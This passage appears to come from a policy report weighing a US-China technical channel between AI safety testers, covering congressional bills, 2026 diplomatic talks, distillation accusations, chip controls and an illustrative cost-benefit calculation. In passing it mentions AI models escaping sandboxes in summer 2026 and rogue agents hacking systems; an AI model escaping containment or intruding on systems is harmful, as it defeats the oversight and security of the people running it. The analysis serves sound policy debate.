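Congress could also encourage contact by telling CAISI whom to work with. Senators tried to establish the old AI Safety Institute in law in April 2024, when Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with Todd Young and two other senators from both parties. The bill would have directed the Commerce Department, the State Department and OSTP to seek a coalition with "like-minded" governments, a description that fit Britain or Japan far better than China. It was part of a bipartisan AI package that Cantwell moved through her committee that year, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* notes. The bill expired at the end of that Congress.

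Similar language in a new law for CAISI would give its staff a clear reason to work with allies. It would not by itself forbid a meeting with Chinese testers, but an official who wanted one would still have to justify it under some other task.

Letters about the old institute show that even contacts with friendly countries can be contentious. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee questioned how the institute would choose outside research partners. In November 2024, when the international network of institutes met in San Francisco, Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department whether a British research group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as a foreign agent. Two months later Cruz, a Texas Republican, became chairman of the Senate committee that oversees NIST.

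The next chance to change the rules is the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. The Senate version, sponsored by Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, would tighten research security and the rules for AI, according to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Congress had not passed a final bill by 6 December 2026.

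The history of the SAFE Research Act shows why the last stage matters, when negotiators from the two chambers combine their versions of the defense bill into one text. They can drop a clause that the House has passed or keep one that the Senate never debated. Members then usually have to accept or reject the whole bill, including its provisions for military pay and equipment.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would do | Status | Effect on a technical channel |
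|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act | Hawley | Ban AI research with any Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body | In committee since January 2025 | Would end it |
| SAFE Research Act | Moolenaar | Deny grants to university researchers with "hostile" ties | Passed the House in 2025; dropped from the final defence bill | Would deter academics from joining |
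| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act | Moolenaar and Banks | Ban federal research funds for work with blacklisted bodies | Introduced in May 2026 | Would probably exclude BAAI |
| Frank Wolf Space Security Act | Webster | Restrict bilateral work by NASA, OSTP and the National Space Council | Introduced | Could affect CAISI staff working through OSTP |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell, Young and others | Give the AI Safety Institute a statute and seek a coalition of like-minded governments | Expired in January 2025 | Favoured allies without banning contact with China |
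| Defence bill for 2027 | Wicker, in the Senate | Tighten research security and AI governance, among many other subjects | Pending on 6 December 2026 | Depends on the final text |

### Reactions to the 2026 talks

The most specific support for a technical channel came from 29 House Democrats on 18 September 2026, a week before the two governments announced their agreement. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), the letter requested, among other things, a standing crisis line for AI emergencies and a dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers. The governments agreed on something close to the crisis line but have not announced a researcher dialogue, which would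 be closer to a technical channel.

Cantwell and 16 other senators wrote to Trump on 23 September. They wanted the talks to cover standards for developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical ways to verify that both countries were keeping to an agreement. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) identifies all 17 as Democrats and reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. A mutual pause would require much more than a channel between testers, since each government would have to stop development at its own companies and check that the other's companies had stopped.

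Democrats also demanded a hard line on technology. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that while Xi was on his way to meet Trump, Senate Democrats, including their leader Chuck Schumer, pressed the president over his dealings with China, and that the meeting revived the argument about export controls on AI. A senator can consistently want American and Chinese testers to discuss sandboxes and oppose selling China the chips to train stronger models.

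In a letter to Trump on 18 September, Moolenaar warned against concessions and called for more effort to keep American AI technology from China, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). On 10 November he said there were "real limits" to dialogue, and that the Chinese Communist Party would happily keep talking while it carried on as before. But he also approved of Trump's effort to build a relationship with Xi, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Speaks at Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation* (2026). He was speaking about diplomacy in general, so it is hard to infer from his remarks how he would vote on an incident channel.

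Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, defended the talks more directly in early November. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents to hack its systems and water authorities any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

Neither Democratic letter's publicised requests included a briefing or a vote in Congress. Republican complaints about secrecy have concerned chips. In a television discussion taped on 3 December, Mike Turner of Ohio said that the administration had damaged the House's ability to oversee Nvidia's chip sales to China by withholding information. Don Bacon of Nebraska said that voters had punished his party in November for acting as a "rubber stamp", according to *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). Members with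 such complaints could easily ask next what American officials have told Beijing about AI models.

The new Congress that meets in January 2027 will partly determine who asks about engagement with Chinese AI institutions. The House has to renew the Select Committee every two years, and the majority party's leaders decide whether to propose renewal. Moolenaar expects many investigations to start that January and hopes the committee will remain bipartisan.

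### Does scrutiny stop leaks or deter harmless exchange?

Congressional scrutiny probably both deters engagement and prevents leaks, but researchers have measured the deterrence better because a prevented leak leaves little evidence. The Select Committee can point to risky appointments and weak monitoring at the Pentagon, which are good reasons for tighter checks. It has not published an estimate of how much secret or commercially valuable knowledge its work has kept from China.

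Scrutiny can also produce false alarms. In 2013 Wolf publicised allegations about Bo Jiang, a Chinese researcher working at a NASA centre in Virginia, and the FBI arrested him as he was leaving for China. He eventually pleaded guilty to a minor offence, misusing a government computer. Prosecutors found no secret information on the computer.

Limits on scientists' meetings would also not block some of the ways China may acquire American AI. For example, stopping CAISI from talking to Tsinghua would not prevent distillation.

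The evidence of deterrence is stronger, though little of it concerns AI safety or Congress. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 42 per cent said they were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey, and the Asian American Scholar Forum, which helped conduct it, later campaigned against the SAFE Research Act. Much of the fear came from the Justice Department's China Initiative, a series of prosecutions that ended in 2022.

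In *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (2024), Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared life scientists who had worked with partners in China to those who had worked with partners elsewhere. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating grant recipients' foreign ties in 2018, the scientific output of those with partners in China fell relative to the others'. This is better evidence that investigations hinder research than what scientists say about their fears, but it comes from medicine and biology, and it does not show whether the lost projects were harmless.

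The evidence on AI safety is mostly anecdotal. According to Asia Society, CAISI's officials have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers. Fear of Congress could explain this, but so could instructions from the White House or a lack of time. Scrutiny also makes people in China cautious. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology companies declined to meet a visiting delegation of congressional advisers in the summer of 2026. The delegation had arrived just as the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models.

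A narrow reporting rule would probably do less harm than a broad ban. CAISI could tell the relevant committees in advance which Chinese institutions it planned to meet and what kinds of material it would share, and report urgent incident calls afterwards. Congress would learn of a risky exchange in time to object, and a scientist discussing a published benchmark would have less reason to fear a hostile letter later. The rule could still deter people from taking part if members used the reports mainly to embarrass those named in them.

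## Is a technical channel prudent or naive?

Supporters of a technical channel want American and Chinese testers to talk because one accident could hurt both countries, whatever the two governments think of each other. American critics reply that China would use the talks to obtain technology, chips or status and give little back. Some Chinese scholars and state media suspect that Americans invoke safety to hold China back.

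### The insurance argument

The main case for a channel has four premises:

1. Some AI failures would harm both countries.
2. Neither country can prevent these failures alone.
3. Technical contact would make them less likely or less costly.
4. The contact would cost less than the harm it avoids.

If all four are true, each country should want the channel even if it expects no goodwill from the other. People buy fire insurance partly because a fire could start next door, whether or not they trust their neighbours. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that serious talks require only that both sides understand how badly a loss of control could hurt them.

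The comparison is imperfect because a court can enforce an insurer's contract to pay, but nobody could force CAISI or a Chinese laboratory to answer the other's questions. Each side would have to rely on the other finding the exchange worthwhile.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is plausible, mainly because companies in both countries use much of the same software. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a common server program exposes hospitals in both Ohio and Hangzhou. Singer of the Carnegie Endowment notes that people anywhere could misuse a model, wherever its developer is based. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that the most pressing risks cross borders, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

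The Center for American Progress suggests that China's leaders also have their own reason to worry, because an AI system causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. But it suspects that they are most afraid of an American company releasing a model too quickly, because they believe they have their own companies under control. If so, the two governments could agree that an accident would hurt both of them and still disagree about who has to change. None of the known escapes of summer 2026 did serious damage in both countries, so the claim that an accident would hurt both depends on what more capable models might do.

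The second premise is strongest for models with published weights. Once Moonshot has released a model, the US government cannot recall it, and the Center for American Progress reports that the administration exempted Chinese models with published weights from its pre-release review. China cannot make OpenAI build a better sandbox. But each country can repair its own software, protect its own laboratories and test its own companies' models. Anthropic could have prevented its summer intrusions without China's help by configuring its test network correctly. A channel can only help with the danger that remains after each country has done this work, and nobody knows how much danger will remain.

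The third premise has the least evidence, because the two governments have never run a technical exchange on frontier models. The closest thing to a trial is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing for extreme risks, which Singer treats as a sign that concern about such risks is no longer one-sided. The laboratory used British software, which also shows that Chinese testers can adopt foreign methods. But it did so without an official channel, so the example supports open publication at least as well as it supports a link with CAISI.

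Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, believes that Americans could influence China by honestly showing what they have observed and how they are responding. The Center for American Progress, which quotes her, wanted the American delegation to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and then take questions. Such a briefing could reduce risk, because a Chinese developer that learned why a sandbox had failed could check its own for the same fault. This works only if the developer hears about the briefing and is willing to pay for the repair.

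James Andrew Lewis, the former negotiator who prefers standards to arms control, told a Brookings audience that the two countries perceive the risks differently, China Daily reported. That is a reason to doubt a technical channel, because Chinese and American testers could agree on how to measure a dangerous skill while their governments disagreed about whether it mattered.

### How much supporters want

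People who favour contact want it for different purposes. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists in government agencies to share ideas and research regularly, without negotiating. Under their proposal, neither side would make its safety work conditional on the other's. They think the two sides could discuss red lines or limits on releases later, after rebuilding some trust.

Matt Sheehan of Carnegie is about as cautious. He told the Brookings audience that the best near-term result may be "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. Before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) accepted in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down, but thought they still had plenty to discuss.

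The Center for American Progress wants much more. It proposes that officials, scientists, companies and independent safety groups from both countries discuss how to "pace the frontier", or moderate the speed of AI development. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, would use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, arguing that China would not pause either. An exchange of definitions and test methods could therefore satisfy MacCarthy and Schonander but give the Center for American Progress little of what it wants.

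### Learning about the other side

Contact could also help each country understand the other's progress and weaknesses. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made this argument at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that she called dialogue a form of "self-preservation" for the United States. She argued that if Americans stopped talking, they would lose sight of where Chinese AI was going, what had succeeded or failed, and where it was vulnerable, and would be even less able to exploit those vulnerabilities.

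CAISI already knows a good deal about Chinese models because it can download them. But an American tester cannot learn from Kimi K3's weights which results worried Moonshot's staff before the release, or whether a regulator asked to see those results. The tester might learn this from a conversation. Questions can also reveal information, since an engineer who keeps asking about one kind of sandbox failure has probably had to deal with it.

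Chinese participants would learn in the same way. They might learn more than the Americans about models, because the leading American companies keep their weights secret and CAISI has paused its reports. The Americans might learn more about official decisions, because China's regulators and party commissions work largely out of public view, while journalists, courts and Congress expose much of what happens in Washington. It is hard to say which side would learn more overall.

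Arguing for the channel on intelligence grounds can also weaken the safety case for it. A Chinese official who read Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities would have good reason to send people who knew little and to tell them not to share much. American security officials could do the same. The most useful intelligence may therefore be what both sides want to reveal, such as evidence that they test new models seriously. Even then, a well-prepared delegation could give a false impression.

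### Would China take the technology?

American officials made their most detailed accusation in September 2026. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

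The phrase "Likely with Chinese government awareness" matters most for a technical channel. If the government knew and did nothing, American officials have less reason to believe its promises about how a state-supported laboratory would use CAISI's material. But awareness does not imply direction, and the agencies did not give their evidence for this judgement. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1, so the list must either cover later versions or contain a mistake.

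China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly in computing power. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but said it was still willing to hold the AI dialogue. The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies distil Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

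In its reply, the commerce ministry mostly defends distillation and says little to deny that the six companies did what the American agencies described. The agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate. The dispute is largely about permission, because American companies' terms forbid this use of their models, while many Chinese developers let anyone download theirs.

Reuters has found evidence that does not depend on American intelligence. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese models (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). An earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems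 (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

Taken together, this is strong evidence that Chinese companies and military researchers want American capabilities and use what they can get, but weaker evidence about the people who test models for safety. Still, the Shanghai AI Laboratory also trains models, and the state supervises all the likely counterparts. CAISI would be wise to assume that anything it shares will reach Chinese developers and perhaps the armed forces.

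Supporters can accept that assumption and still favour a channel. Distillers use commercial products, so cancelling a meeting between testers would not stop them. Under that assumption, the channel should carry only material that Americans would be content for a Chinese company to have.

The Center for American Progress thinks this material includes some advanced research, and it wants both countries to publish their latest work on alignment and on keeping models under control. It argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the American research to make their open-weight models safer. But it thinks the government and companies should protect other American technology from Chinese attempts to obtain it. Separating the safety research from the technology to be protected would need constant attention, since a model that is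 easier to control is often a better product too.

### A counterpart without authority

Chinese testers cannot order a company to delay a model, so Americans might give away useful knowledge without any change in what Chinese companies do. CAISI cannot order a delay either, so the Chinese side could make the same objection.

The weakness matters little when two laboratories compare scores, but much more when governments want to hold back dangerous models, so MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials to attend alongside the specialists. But before the talks, they mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the party's most powerful leaders, and worried that he would make a narrow technical exchange political.

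Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that a "green light from the top" in Beijing matters even if the first talks achieve little, China Daily reports. A Chinese laboratory director who knows the leadership approves of a subject can discuss it with less fear.

Before the New York talks, Reuters reported that American officials had also floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Companies control their own releases, so this would reduce the problem of authority. But the Center for American Progress considered self-policing inadequate after the summer's escapes, and companies have commercial reasons not to disclose their failures.

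### Chips for safety

"Chips for safety" is a proposed bargain in which the United States would relax its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. Critics of the talks fear that China will use every discussion of safety to ask for chips, as it did in Geneva in 2024.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, believes China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap in AI, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. He would pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls, so that the United States could choose its own rules while it is ahead and then press China to adopt them.

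Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American team in Geneva, now works for Anthropic. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within the United States' control for keeping its lead. Anthropic argues that a lead also helps safety, because companies in a close race have less time to test their models. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that export controls hold back.

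Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider the bargain. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and notes that China built powerful AI despite them. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, has a narrower criticism. He thinks that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder.

Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. If he is right that China joined the talks because it was behind, chip sales that closed the gap could weaken its interest in them. Harsher competition could also weaken that interest, if Triolo is right.

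Events in 2026 suggest that the two governments can keep chip controls separate from safety talks, at least for a while. The United States tightened its controls shortly before the Shenzhen summit, and Trump and Xi still discussed AI there. China may also want relief less than it did in 2024. According to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), chip controls were absent from the Beijing summit partly because China had moved closer to self-sufficiency. Chinese-made chips made up more than 41 per cent of shipments in China's AI accelerator market in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The same analysis reports that the US Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to around ten Chinese companies, but that Nvidia had not yet delivered any. Washington had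 therefore offered some relief without receiving a safety promise, and China had been slow to accept it.

Chips will probably come up again, since the Fudan researchers also call them the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. The best answer to the objection is to leave chips to trade officials. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want chip controls kept off the agenda of safety talks. CAISI's testers cannot offer China chips, although their department runs the controls.

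It may be harder to keep pressure out of talks about slowing AI development. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual one. China would give up much less by exchanging test methods, so an exchange should not require such pressure.

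### Status without change, and false comfort

China could enjoy the prestige of working with American testers while its companies carried on as before. The Fudan University researchers read Bessent's remarks in May as the first public American acknowledgement that China was a peer in AI. But Bessent was talking about political talks, on television, during a presidential visit, and a workshop on scoring rules would add little prestige to that. The two institutes could limit the prestige further by holding no signing ceremony and announcing only finished work, such as a published comparison of scores. If they had nothing to publish after a year, the Americans could leave without much embarrassment.

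The German Marshall Fund describes the recent history of engagement as mostly frustrating, but argues that "low expectations should not mean no expectations".

False comfort would be harder to prevent. A minister who hears that American and Chinese experts are "working on AI safety" may feel less need to fund a testing institute or to ask a company to delay a risky release. The experts could also agree on a test that misses the danger. Singer points out that tests in both countries are new and mostly unstandardised, and that models change after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. If CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory both passed a model, their agreement might persuade people that it was safe even if both had made the same mistake.

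Testers can partly answer this by stating in every joint result which dangers they did not test for. Keeping separate tests alongside the shared ones would also help, because two different methods are less likely to miss the same thing. Neither precaution would stop a politician from exaggerating what the channel does.

### What Chinese critics fear

Many Chinese specialists support technical exchange. Xiao Qian calls a broad cooperation agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow work on evaluation, terminology and incidents. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and influential foreign policy institute, warned in May that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

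Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging evaluation and red-team methods, but only if the exchange is reciprocal. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also opposes using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, according to AI Safety in China.

Bessent gave her some grounds for concern. According to the Fudan University researchers' summary of his remarks, he justified talks by citing the American lead and the threat from non-state actors, but he also wanted to put American best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". The researchers read this as an ambition to compete over norms. A Chinese tester who accepted CAISI's methods could find Washington presenting them abroad as the American standard.

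On 30 August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV set out conditions for the September talks. The account often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Under these conditions, the two sides would decide together which dangers are genuine security threats and which are only technological competition, and the United States would first have to show that its own companies faced the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.

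The Center for American Progress found these conditions more promising than their tone suggested. It welcomed the distinction as a starting point and noted a Chinese suggestion of "joint testing and possible regulation" for capabilities that could cause serious harm. It also considered the demand about American companies mostly met, because state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits. That assessment is generous, since the audits don't begin until January 2028 and the rules of the federal review were still secret.

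Chinese writers are especially suspicious of Anthropic. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accuses the company of advising Washington on how to contain China's AI sector. Another Fudan University analysis argues that its public concern for safety strengthens its position in the market. A company can profit from a true warning, so Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't settle whether the dangers are real. But the suspicion may lead Chinese readers to discount evidence that comes mainly from Anthropic, which is a reason to have government testers reproduce it.

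Access to models is a more practical grievance. When Anthropic found in April that Mythos could discover unknown software flaws, it gave selected organisations early access so they could fix their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that chief executive Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks and hospitals may use software with the same flaws. A complete blockade on advanced models, computing power and technical standards would gravely threaten China's national security, according to an essay in China-US Focus.

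A technical channel cannot resolve this grievance, because access for Chinese institutions has become what Triolo calls "politically radioactive" in Washington. Distillation makes the grievance worse, because Americans who believe that Moonshot copied Fable 5 will not want to give a Chinese laboratory Mythos, and without it Chinese specialists will find it easier to believe that safety is a pretext.

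The suspicion about containment also has some basis, since McGuire wants safety agreements that would constrain Chinese development, along with modest limits on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against using the talks to make China restrict its open-source models or limit what its models can do. If American negotiators promise not to do this, they could make the promise more believable by offering the same kind of information they request.

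### A break-even calculation

The fourth premise, that a channel costs less than the harm it avoids, is a matter of arithmetic, though nobody has reliable figures. From the American side, a channel is worth having if

*p* × *C* × *s* > *L* + *R*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a serious incident that harms both countries, *C* is what the incident would cost the United States, *s* is the share of that expected cost that the channel averts, *L* is the expected yearly cost of leaks, and *R* is the cost of running the channel. All the numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

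| | Exchanging definitions | Exchanging unreleased test results |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a serious shared incident | 2% | 2% |
| Cost if it happens | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without a channel | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Share of the loss averted | 1% | 5% |
| Yearly benefit | $20 million | $100 million |
| Expected yearly cost of leaks | $1 million | $300 million |
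| Running cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Net result | Gain of $17 million | Loss of $202 million |
| Share averted at which it breaks even | 0.15% | 15.1% |

The $300 million comes from a 10 per cent yearly chance that the test results help a rival or an attacker do $3 billion of damage. In this example, sharing results brings five times the benefit of sharing definitions, but the expected cost of leaks is 300 times as high, which outweighs the extra benefit. If better safeguards cut the chance of a damaging leak to below about 3.3 per cent, sharing results would also be worthwhile.

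Leaks hardly matter when the channel shares definitions, so whether it is prudent depends on the share of the loss it averts. That share needs to be only 0.15 per cent, which seems a low threshold, but the channel would not reach it if nobody used the definitions.

The size of the incident can also reverse the result. If the incident would cost $1 trillion, sharing unreleased results would avert $1 billion a year in expected losses and produce a net gain of $698 million. This helps explain why people who fear a catastrophe are often willing to share more than people who expect costly but ordinary accidents. A cautious government might also pay more than the expected loss to reduce the chance of a disaster, just as households pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

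But the formula leaves out the possibility that the channel makes an incident more likely. Leaked results could help a careless developer build a more dangerous model, or officials could feel falsely reassured and drop other precautions. In the second column, the whole safety benefit would disappear if these effects raised the yearly chance of an incident from 2 per cent to a little over 2.1 per cent. This threshold is the same whether the incident would cost $100 billion or $1 trillion, so a larger potential catastrophe does not by itself justify sharing more.
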